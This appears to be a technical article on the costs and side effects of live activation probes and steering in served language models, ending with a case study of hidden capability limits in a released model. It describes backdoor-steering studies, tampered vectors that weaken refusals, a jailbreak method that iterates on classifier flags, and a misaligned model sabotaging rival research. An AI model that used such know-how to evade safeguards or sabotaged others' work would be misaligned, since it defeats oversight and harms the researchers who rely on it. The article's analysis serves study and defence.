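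Undercurrent lets an operator set a time limit on an inline probe, for example 250 milliseconds. In vLLM, the whole batch stops during that time, including requests the probe isn't reading. With 64 users in the batch, one timeout causes a total of 16 seconds of waiting. Khatri recommends against these timed waits when many people use the server at once. Aborting a request isn't immediate, because vLLM plans a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model usually produces at least one more token after the alarm.

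The formula omits what may be Undercurrent's largest overhead on a GPU. To save time, a server can record the sequence of GPU operations for one step, called a *CUDA graph*, and replay it for every later token. Undercurrent copies activations with hooks, small pieces of Python code attached to each layer, and a replayed recording skips them. The operator therefore has to turn the graphs off, which can slow down every request on the server, monitored or not.

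A monitor can read activations without this slowdown. Reflection AI kept CUDA graphs on while Beam generated its answers with the probe connected. A comparison of monitors should therefore use the server's normal, fully optimised speed as its baseline. If the graphs are turned off in the baseline, the comparison will understate how much the monitor slows the server.

### What "no measurable latency" leaves out

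Liu and colleagues report "no noticeable latency overhead" on A100 GPUs when they compare generating with their added noise to generating without it. This is plausible, since adding a vector is a small operation. But their detector needs ten answers to each question, so most of its overhead compared with a service that answers once comes from generating the extra answers.

In the earlier example, ten noisy forks add 48% to the arithmetic. With a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, they would add 500%. An operator can reduce this overhead by generating fewer answers, but detection gets worse.

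When the monitor adds noise to the activations, the ten answers can run as ten rows of the same batch, each with its own noise, whereas ten altered sets of weights would each need a separate pass. On a quiet server, ten answers might take little longer than one. On a busy server, the extra rows take up capacity that other users could have used. The score is available only after all ten answers are complete, so the method is poorly suited to text that appears on the screen as the model writes it.

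Feng and colleagues timed ordinary steering on seven tasks, using Gemma 2 9B on one H100 GPU. They compared AUSteer, which changes at most 100 entries, with two older methods that change whole attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part).

| Method | Time per question | Time for all seven tasks | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 s | 53 min 12 s | – |
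| AUSteer | 0.46 s | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |
| SADI | 0.47 s | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| ITI | 0.50 s | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |

On a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, AUSteer increased the time for one task from 3 minutes 46 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds, or 3.5%. The added time is small, but much larger than you would expect from the amount of extra arithmetic. SADI and ITI both change whole attention heads, yet ITI added more than three times as much time as SADI, so the details of the software probably matter more than how many numbers it changes.

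The Gemma timings all come from a server that handled one question at a time and applied the same steering to every question in a task. In a shared batch, one user might need steering against flattery, another might need a different vector at a different strength, and most might need none. The server would then have to match each vector to the right row of the batch at every step.

A monitor could steer only some users in a batch without giving up CUDA graphs by adding a vector to every row at every step, with zeros for the users who need no steering. The extra arithmetic would be tiny. The gate could become the slow part. It adds about as much overhead as a probe if it runs on the GPU, but if its decision has to pass through main memory, the model waits for the copy at every token, as it does for an inline probe in Undercurrent. Khatri's library doesn't support steering yet, though it is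 planned.

Checking the steered output takes more time and compute than steering alone. For each token it checks, Kang and Kim's method needs an unsteered pass, a steered pass and another pass for every retry. In a model with 32 layers, that could require seven passes for one token. In practice, throughput fell by only about 16% and the time per token rose by about 20%, because the software skips steering whenever the unsteered model gives one token a much higher probability than the rest. The method is more than twice as fast as SpotLight, an older method that steers attention.

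That 20% overhead might not hold in a large batch. If each user's next token has a one in five chance of needing a second pass, the chance that none of 64 users needs one is less than one in a million, so almost every step would need a second pass. If every user waited for it, the time per token could nearly double, because a second pass has to load the model's weights again even if it serves only a few users. The server could instead compute steered and unsteered versions side by side in the same pass, but it would then do extra work for many tokens that didn't need it.

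The number of parameters a steering method adds can also understate the compute it needs. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained module to steer models that handle images and text. The module adds only 0.14% to the model's parameters, but at each layer it takes as input the activations the model would have had without steering. Producing those normally requires a second, unsteered run alongside the first, which would nearly double the arithmetic.

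Gradient-based detectors need a lot of compute because they require a forward run that keeps its intermediate results, followed by a backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward run, or two if the detector also needs gradients for the weights. For the 10,000-token prompt, the two passes together add between 190% and 290% to the arithmetic of the whole request. If the operator waits for the result, all of this delay comes before the first token. Sadhu and colleagues tested one such detector, GradSafe, which needs no training. When they gave it sixteen pairs of examples about regulatory compliance, it beat every guard model they tried on that task, but with its original safety examples it did no better than chance.

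### Costs side by side

The table assumes a model with 20 billion active parameters, a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. Arithmetic percentages are relative to the user's own run. The measured figures come from other models and workloads, so they indicate only the rough scale and can't be used to rank the methods.

| Monitor | Extra arithmetic | Measured cost | When the user waits |
|---|---|---|---|
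| Linear probe at one layer | 0.00004% | For a larger probe, throughput down 0.6% with an extra GPU or 4.8% without (Alfano and colleagues) | Only if the operator holds tokens until the score arrives |
| Guard model with 8 billion active parameters | 40% | Estimate only | Until the guard has read the text, if the operator holds the answer |
| Steering at one layer for every token | 0.00004% | 2.8% to 11.8% more time, one question at a time (Feng and colleagues) | Throughout the answer, slightly |
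| Steering with a check against an unsteered pass | At least one extra pass for each token checked | 20% more time per token, throughput down 16% (Kang and Kim) | At the start, for the ranking, and throughout the answer |
| One fork that shares the prompt | 4.8% | Estimate only | Until the fork finishes, if the operator holds the answer |
| Ten noisy forks that share the prompt | 48% | Estimate only | Until all ten finish, if the operator holds the answer |
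| Gradient-based check of the prompt | 190% to 290% | Estimate only | Before the first token, if the operator holds the answer |
| Attribution patching | About 300% | Estimate only | Not at all, if it runs afterwards on a separate copy |
| Patching sweep over 1,000 sites | About 100,000% | Estimate only | Not at all, since it is practical only after the answer |

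## Whether users receive a different answer

Users can't easily notice that a monitor has changed an answer, because they never see the answer the model would otherwise have given. A monitor can change an answer in three ways. Suppose a user asks for comments on a job application while a monitor steers the model away from flattery. Less praise is the *intended change*. If the model also leaves out a useful suggestion or gets a date wrong, that is a *collateral change*. An *accidental change*, such as "start" instead of "begin", may happen because the monitor altered the order in which a graphics processor added some numbers. Even a read-only monitor can cause this kind of change.

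### A push that outlasts its removal

Steering can keep affecting an answer after the monitor switches it off, both through the words already written and through the key-value cache.

Suppose a new token gives half its attention to each of two earlier tokens, whose cached values are 2 and 4. Attention returns 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If steering had raised the second value to 6 before the monitor was turned off, attention would return 4 instead. Steering also changes the keys, which determine the attention weights. If the second token's weight rises to 0.75 as well, the result is 5. The server computes the new token's keys and values partly from this result, so the change can spread to later tokens.

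In one speech model, altering the activations for about a quarter of a second changed the answer that followed. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. These models often miss the first words when a user interrupts. The researchers took a model's average activations while it listened and subtracted its average activations while it spoke. When an interruption began, they added the resulting vector at one layer for three processing steps, first at full strength, then at two thirds, then at one third.

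The interruptions were questions such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", which make no sense without the first word. The model PersonaPlex answered 28% of them correctly without steering and 45% with it, close to the 49% it answered correctly when it wasn't already speaking. Later steps also gave more attention to the start of the interruption, as one would expect if steering had changed the cached keys. The researchers wanted this lasting effect, but steering applied by mistake could last in the same way.

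The effect can carry over into the next message. Servers often keep a conversation's cache to avoid processing earlier messages again. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 160 real chats and found that about 64% of the prompt tokens repeated the previous turn. If the server reuses a cache that it filled during steering, the next answer starts from altered keys and values, even if the user has changed the subject. Many services also begin every conversation with the same instructions, and a server can share that part of the cache among users. Steering those tokens for one user could then affect others, unless the server keeps steered and unsteered entries separate.

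Recomputing the cache can't change text that the user has already read. If that text contains something odd, it will still be in the unsteered model's context, and the model may continue in the same way.

### When rounding decides between two words

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a token's score is 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each 0.004. Adding the four small numbers first gives 0.016, and the total rounds to 1.02. If another token scores 1.01, which word the user reads depends on the order of addition. Many servers use the BF16 number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

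Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to server load. Kernels, the programs that run on a graphics processor, may split a long sum among many cores, and how they split it can depend on the batch size. The server would produce the same answer every time if the batch were exactly the same, but users can't control which other requests are in it.

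The company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A read-only monitor can have the same effect. If its hooks force the operator to turn off CUDA graphs, or make the server write out a number that would otherwise stay inside a kernel, the server may run different kernels that round differently. A slow probe can change which requests run together, and a hidden copy adds a row to the batch. Xin and colleagues also point out that the server groups numbers differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates 50. So if a monitor stops an answer and the server later rereads the text to continue it, the same words may get slightly different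 keys and values.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They ran five open models at temperature 0 and compared each request's output in a batch with its output in a reference run that other requests could not affect. They counted only the tokens up to the first difference, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. Across three benchmarks, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of these tokens.

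Even such a low rate can affect most long answers. On mathematics problems, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.48%. If every token carried that risk, a 500-token answer would have about a 91% chance of differing somewhere.

Most of these differences probably don't matter to users. In four of the five models, the reference run's token was always among the batched run's top three candidates. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard server, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Reasoning models may be more sensitive. In the one Chu and colleagues tested, about 10% of changes involved a token outside the top 50. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's answer can change its chain of thought and affect accuracy.

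Rounding is no stronger an objection to read-only monitors than to forks. These studies varied the batch and did not attach a monitor, so they don't show how often a probe's hooks change a word. Rounding matters more when an operator tests a monitor, because an intervention can seem to have changed answers that would have varied anyway.

Rounding and steering also affect the cache differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chu and colleagues found that rounding differences in the last layer's cached keys and values stayed small and steady until the first changed token, then jumped more than fortyfold. Steering can alter the cache before any token changes, so a tester who compares only the texts could miss an effect that appears many tokens later.

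### Getting the same answer at any load

A server is *batch-invariant* if other people's requests cannot change the numbers it computes for a user. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, even the fastest batch-invariant version was slower, taking 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds on the ordinary server.

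Later systems reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a batch-invariant mode that slows SGLang, a widely used serving engine, by about 34% on average. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. But the slowdown can also affect users who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 requests in a batch needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

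Three systems from 2026 avoid some of this work:

- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, because most kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape.
- MarginGate rechecks a token only when the top two scores are close. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rechecked 18.56% of tokens and made every answer in the tests repeatable. For the reasoning model, it had to recheck 49.5%.
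- Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one the server picks. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own batch-invariant modes.

Detent's overhead is low enough that an operator could use batch-invariant serving for live traffic as well as for tests. The monitor could still change answers by accident, because Detent's guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and settings stay the same, and a monitor's hooks may change which kernels the server runs.

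### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers often check for side effects with multiple-choice questions, which are quick to score. Harabor, Ye and colleagues warned in *Ghost Hunt* (November 24, 2026) that such tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. They had tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

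They first steered along a direction from earlier work by Anthropic, which had used six questions to build a probe for backdoored models. This worked no better than steering in random directions, which is further evidence that a direction can help detect a behaviour without helping to change it. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but somebody who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

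Steering is more likely to cause a mistake in a written answer than in a single-token answer, because a written answer contains many more tokens. If steering caused a mistake at 0.5% of tokens, a test that scores one token per question would be affected on about one question in 200. A 400-token answer would contain at least one mistake about 87% of the time, if mistakes were independent. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one mistake might lead to others.

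Perplexity has a similar weakness, because it measures how well the model predicts somebody else's text. When Fereidouni and colleagues added GAPS to CAST, Gemma's perplexity fell from 16.06 without steering to 15.70 with it. This improvement in prediction doesn't show whether Gemma's own writing got better or worse.

The measure of success can also be misleading. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a steering defence whose measured success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75% to 28% when the metric accounted for the different ways a model can refuse. Ablation began to harm the model's normal performance before it had weakened the backdoor much, though according to the post, this may not apply to larger models.

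Even a test of free-form answers can miss an effect if its questions are too easy. Chang and colleagues also tried their speech steering on a general test of interruptions, and the scores of all three models stayed within the margin of error. But many interruptions began with phrases such as "Hold on", which gave the model time to start listening before the important content. The test could hardly detect the benefit of steering, so it might also have missed some kinds of harm.

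For a safety monitor, the most worrying side effect is a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. Shahani and colleagues found that noise can have this effect. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that a tampered vector can weaken refusals while still working as advertised on harmless prompts. Because the tampering was deliberate, this result is little evidence of how often ordinary vectors do the same. But an operator who tested a vector only on harmless prompts would miss the problem, whatever its cause. Hewitt draws a similar lesson from the vector with four different effects, and urges researchers to rely on strong evaluations because a network may respond to any intervention in complex ways.

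### Most steered users may have done nothing wrong

With a gate, unintended changes occur only in conversations where the gate opens. But if harmful conversations are rare, most of the conversations where it opens will be harmless. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the gate opens in 90% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, in 0.5% of the others. It then opens in 900 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones.

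| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not steered | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 85% of the steered users did nothing wrong. Catching every harmful conversation would lower that share only to 83%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would lower it to 36%. Anthropic's read-only system flagged 0.05% of all traffic in its trial, so a rate that low seems possible, at least for a narrow type of harm.

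A gate that is checked at every token has many more chances to open wrongly. If its errors were independent, it could open at only about one harmless token in 100,000 to keep the error rate at 0.5% of harmless conversations with 500 tokens of answers. The errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the requirement less strict.

Whether 4,995 mistaken interventions are acceptable depends on what they do. If steering repaired 60% of the harmful conversations it reached and noticeably worsened 10% of the harmless ones, it would repair 540 conversations and worsen about 500. That could be worthwhile if the harm is encouragement of suicide, but not if it is mild rudeness. A user who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the question, but a user who gets a slightly worse answer has no reason to try again, and is even less likely to find out if the operator deliberately hides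 the change.

Chang and colleagues tested mistaken interventions. Their system starts steering when it detects a rise in sound energy, so background noise could trigger it. To imitate this, they steered the model at random wrong moments while it answered questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent, which suggests that an occasional mistake need not ruin an answer. But each false trigger caused only a quarter of a second of steering, whereas CAST steers every token of an answer once its gate opens, so a mistake by CAST could do more damage.

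### Measuring the change with paired runs

An operator can measure these changes by running the same conversation with and without the intervention, on hidden copies. Three comparisons separate the causes.

| Runs to compare | What differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, at two different loads | Other requests in the batch | Variation that users already experience |
| No monitor, and monitor attached with steering strength 0 | The monitor's software | Accidental change from the monitor |
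| Monitor attached with strength 0, and with the chosen strength | The intervention | Intended and collateral change |

On a batch-invariant server, the first comparison should show no difference, which makes the other two much easier to interpret.

Both runs also need the same random numbers. LMSYS's deterministic mode lets an operator give each request a seed. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose tokens A and B score −0.5 and −1.0, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6, for totals of −0.2 and −0.4. The model writes A. If steering raises B's score to −0.7, its total becomes −0.1 and the model writes B. Because the random numbers are the same in both runs, the operator knows that steering caused the change.

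The most sensitive measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the next token:

KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities without the intervention, and q₁, q₂, … are the probabilities with it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without steering and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with it, the KL divergence is about 0.027, using natural logarithms. The most likely token is the same in both runs, so the text would not change at temperature 0 even though the divergence is above zero. For comparison, Thinking Machines Lab measured a divergence of around 0.001 between the software that trained a model and the software that generated its answers, and exactly 0 once the two did identical arithmetic.

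The comparison is fair only while both runs have the same preceding text. An operator can stop comparing at the first token that differs, as Chu and colleagues did, or feed the unsteered answer to both runs one token at a time. The second method gives a divergence for every token, but it doesn't show what happens when the steered model continues from its own output, so the operator also needs runs in which each model writes freely.

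Feeding both runs the same text also lets the operator measure how long the effect of steering lasts. The operator steers the first 50 tokens, switches steering off and continues the comparison. Because the text is identical, any remaining divergence on a batch-invariant server must come from the cache. The same measure can reveal software errors. If the gate stays closed throughout a conversation, the divergence between strength 0 and the chosen strength should be exactly 0. A higher figure would suggest that the server had steered the wrong row of the batch or reused another user's steered cache.

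KL divergence measures how much the probabilities moved, but not whether the user got a worse answer. For questions with a checkable answer, the operator should count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If steering corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 100 users got a different result. On an ordinary server, the operator also has to allow for changes due to load, such as the 2.5% that Xin and colleagues found.

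A person or another model should judge each pair of free-form answers, with the two answers in random order and without knowing which came from the steered run. The judge should check facts, omissions and tone as well as overall quality. The test set should include long conversations, as well as harmful requests to check whether the model still refuses them.

The choice of conversations matters as much as the choice of measure. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 10,000 harmless conversations would contain only about 50 that the gate steers. Forcing the gate open on ordinary prompts would give a larger sample, but not of the prompts that cause false alarms. A better method is to run the gate on live traffic without letting it steer, collect the harmless conversations in which it would have opened, and rerun those as hidden pairs. The operator should then report the loss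 of quality in these conversations separately, because an average over all harmless conversations would hide it. If mistaken steering lowers a five-point rating by a full point, that average falls by only 0.005.

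## Hidden steering in Claude Fable 5 and the duty to tell users

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that would deliberately give some users weaker answers without telling them. The company had disclosed this policy in a long public document, and dropped it about two days later after researchers and developers protested. Live interventions usually aim to make answers better or safer, but this one was intended to make them less useful.

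### What the system card said

On June 9, Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and safeguards. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained in its launch post that Mythos 5 would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 would be available to everyone.

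Some of Fable 5's safeguards were visible to users. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The safeguards for frontier model development worked differently. They covered requests for help with, for example, pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model on many machines, or the design of AI chips. The original text, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes at length, said that these safeguards would be invisible to the user and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, they would make Claude less effective, and the card gave three examples of how:

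- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* change its activations.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights, as LoRA does, which a server can apply to selected requests.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch post left out the hidden limits. They appeared only in Section 1.5 of a 319-page card. The post listed the three visible categories and included a promise to inform users whenever a switch occurred, so readers could reasonably have concluded that every such safeguard was visible.

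Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives the same share of traffic. The 0.05% figure from Anthropic's shadow deployment is for a different safeguard.

The estimate of 0.03% amounts to 300 requests in every million, but the affected organisations might have met the limits often. If all organisations sent equal amounts of traffic, and 0.1% of them sent all the affected requests, the limits would have applied to 30% of those organisations' requests. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI models are likely to send more traffic than most. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the 300 requests concerned frontier development. Anthropic later said that hiding the limits had allowed "very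 few false positives", but it didn't give a rate.

### Did steering ever run?

Anthropic's account does not show that a steering vector changed any user's answer. In the original card, Anthropic gave the three methods as examples. In the revised card's section on the model's welfare, it says only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of them. It does not name a method in its statement about the reversal either. The case is therefore better evidence about how people react to hidden interventions than about steering as a technique.

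The welfare section shows that weakening one ability can disrupt others. Early prototypes of the interventions caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic then tracked distress with internal probes and outward signs, and found no increase in the version it launched. That result does not show whether users still got good answers when the classifier wrongly flagged their requests. In the original card, Anthropic said it expected the interventions to have minimal effect on the model's behaviour apart from limiting help with frontier development. Paired runs on wrongly flagged requests could have tested that.

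The card's changelog for June 11 records that Anthropic replaced the safeguards and rewrote Section 1.5. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version, and kept the welfare section with a note that it describes the old safeguards. The current card therefore shows that an earlier version existed, but readers need a quotation or an old copy to find out what Anthropic first told users.

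### How the visible safeguards work

For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a cascade that starts with a probe, like those described earlier. After an alarm in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 responds and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason and a category. If they have chosen automatic switching, the response records the switch instead.

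These safeguards make many visible mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed at least one switch in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Because the switch is visible, outsiders can also measure how it affects the quality of the work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. If the switches had happened at random and Opus had performed as well as usual after them, Fable's score would have been about 86.9%. The difference may be chance, or the safeguards may have interrupted the harder tasks, but the loss was modest. Testers could not have made a similar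 comparison for the hidden limits, because they would not have known which trials were affected.

### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this kind of help. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not deter the developers most willing to break them. thezvi reports that the company later clarified its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless.

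Anthropic hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker learns from each notice whether a particular wording triggered the classifier, and an automated attack can use that signal to improve its next attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites prompts based on whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. The method has found jailbreaks that work across many requests.

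An attacker can learn from a single request whether a wording triggers a visible safeguard. If the limits are hidden, the attacker has to work out whether an answer is worse than it should be. For example, if the unrestricted model completes 60% of a certain kind of task and the restricted one completes 50%, reliably detecting the difference takes nearly 400 tasks with each version, by the usual statistical standards.

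Hidden limits can also be narrower for this reason. If attackers can search for wordings that just escape a visible classifier, the operator has to flag a wider range of requests to catch the disguised ones, and that range includes more harmless requests. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. The hidden version was better for someone whose harmless request would have triggered only the wider, visible classifier.

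The argument is sound within limits, but Anthropic did not apply it consistently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why the company did not use hidden limits against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more urgent, if they resist attack better. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the deciding factor was time, since a visible safeguard has to be robust and takes longer to get right. That is a reason to delay the release or to hide a safeguard while building a better one, but hardly a reason to hide it permanently.

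It is also unclear how well hiding the limits would have worked against the intended targets. A commenter on the same post predicted that Chinese developers would study the weak answers for a few hours and then treat them like refusals. Another replied that people who had never seen the unrestricted model's work would have nothing to compare the answers with. A well-funded laboratory could probably afford to run the several hundred test tasks in the example above, but most ordinary users could not. The users Anthropic least wanted to affect might therefore have had the most trouble detecting the limits.

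### What users could not do

Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, explained the problem from the perspective of a small software business. Ready's travel app uses a search-ranking model that he trained himself, and many ordinary companies now do similar work. If Claude gives bad advice about such a model, the user can't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy has taken effect. The user therefore doesn't know whether to add information, give up, or take the question to another tool.

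Hidden limits also prevent users from reporting mistakes. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, complaints about visible false alarms had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Without such complaints, the company would have less information about errors and less pressure to fix them, and it could widen the policy without outsiders noticing. One commenter's experience after the reversal supports this. Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the work was so good that the commenter learned of the switch only from the notice. The example also suggests that a visible switch need not harm the user much.

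A hidden change could also affect researchers' findings. A scientist who uses Fable to code an experiment could conclude that an idea had failed when the implementation was deliberately weak. Anthropic did not say in its description that the model inserted bugs. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, acknowledged that the company had not gone as far as manipulating people's work. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could not trust it for his own research.

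Hidden limits can harm many more people than those whose requests they affect. thezvi imagines the limits applying to 0.03% of requests while people worry about them in 3%. At most one worry in 100 would then be justified. The 3% is hypothetical, but some people did worry. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in safety research, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the limits. This made them very hesitant to use Fable. A visible safeguard that stopped ten times as many requests might well have disrupted less work.

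Hidden limits also make it harder to detect a model that is misbehaving on its own. The system card discusses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. It lists as one safeguard, which it rates as weak, that those developers would probably notice clumsy or inexplicable actions. But developers who know that Anthropic may be weakening answers about AI development might attribute such actions to company policy instead of reporting them.

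Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users were told about it. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Lambert saw the policy as protecting the company's lead. thezvi thought safety and competition both played a part, and considered either a legitimate reason to restrict the model. This dispute is separate from the one over disclosure, since telling users about a restriction doesn't make it fair. But disclosure matters more when the operator benefits from a worse answer, because the user then has less reason to trust the operator's judgement about when to intervene.

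### The reversal and its price

Anthropic announced the change late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release. Requests that the classifier flagged as frontier development would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also accepted the broader principle that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

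The company acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) quotes this part of the company's statement, which gives no figure for the increase. If the number of affected requests rose tenfold, from 300 to 3,000 in a million, most of the additional people affected would probably have done nothing wrong. But they would know what had happened and get an answer from a capable model. They could also complain through a feedback command in Anthropic's coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for developers.

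Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the invisible limits but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this category. Mythos 5 also favoured the visible version when Anthropic interviewed it about the safeguards, but still expressed some concerns.

### Telling users that, or telling them when

Anthropic had published the policy behind the Fable 5 dispute, though the dispute is often described as one about secrecy. It had told people that it would weaken some answers, and roughly which kinds, but not when it was doing so. An operator can disclose an intervention each time it happens, only as a general policy, or not at all, and each choice gives users and attackers different information.

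| Disclosure | What the user knows | What the user can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing, unless the answer is obviously wrong | Nothing directly |
| General | Some answers on certain subjects may be altered | Object to the policy, or avoid the product for those subjects | Which subjects to disguise, but not whether a disguise worked |
| At each occurrence | The safeguard acted on this request | Report a mistake, rephrase, or use another tool | Whether each attempt triggered the safeguard |

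General disclosure helped a good deal in this case. Ready found the passage on the day of the release, others shared it, and Anthropic changed course within about two days. If Anthropic had published nothing, the limits might have lasted for months, since users had no practical way to detect them. But other companies may have wrongly concluded from the backlash that they should leave such passages out to avoid similar protests.

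But general disclosure does little for the individual user. It makes everyone who works near the restricted subject suspicious without giving them a way to check whether they are right. It also works only if people see it, so a notice that appears in a long technical document but not in the launch post is closer to no disclosure than the table suggests.

thezvi raises an objection to any strict duty to disclose: every AI company already inhibits some answers in ways that users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. Nobody expects a notice each time such training affects a sentence, and it is hard to see how a company could provide one, since the training is part of the model and there is no unaltered answer to compare with. A gated intervention is different in two ways. The operator's software knows when it acts, so a notice is technically easy. And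 the intervention gives some users a different model from the one that everybody else gets under the same name, so a user can't rely on published tests or other people's experience. Users of a trained model at least share the same limits, and anyone can test for them.

The case for notifying users each time is therefore strongest when an intervention makes the answer less useful for the user's purpose. It is weaker for interventions such as activation capping, which keeps a model in its assistant role. Someone in distress might not benefit from being told mid-conversation that software has adjusted the reply. An operator could reasonably explain such a policy in general terms beforehand and make the details available afterwards. This exception should be narrow, because an operator can describe almost any intervention as good for the user.

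An operator can also give users more than a general notice without handing attackers an immediate signal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that Claude Fable, when asked for its view, described a narrow, publicly announced limit as defensible. It also called for independent audits of what the interventions target and, ideally, a notice at each occurrence for users whose identity the operator has verified. Claude had read articles about the dispute, which probably influenced its answer, so the answer is weak evidence of an independent opinion. Both proposals are still sensible. An auditor could count the false positives without revealing the classifier's boundary, and the operator could notify verified users because it could withdraw their access if they used the notices to plan an attack.

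Audits don't help a user whose answer is wrong today, and verification favours established organisations over people like Ready. A delayed notice would reach everyone. For example, the operator could send each customer a weekly list of the requests it had altered. An attacker could still learn from the list, but would have to wait days between rounds of attempts. Customers would have to wait too, and might already have used the faulty answer.

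### What Anthropic has said since

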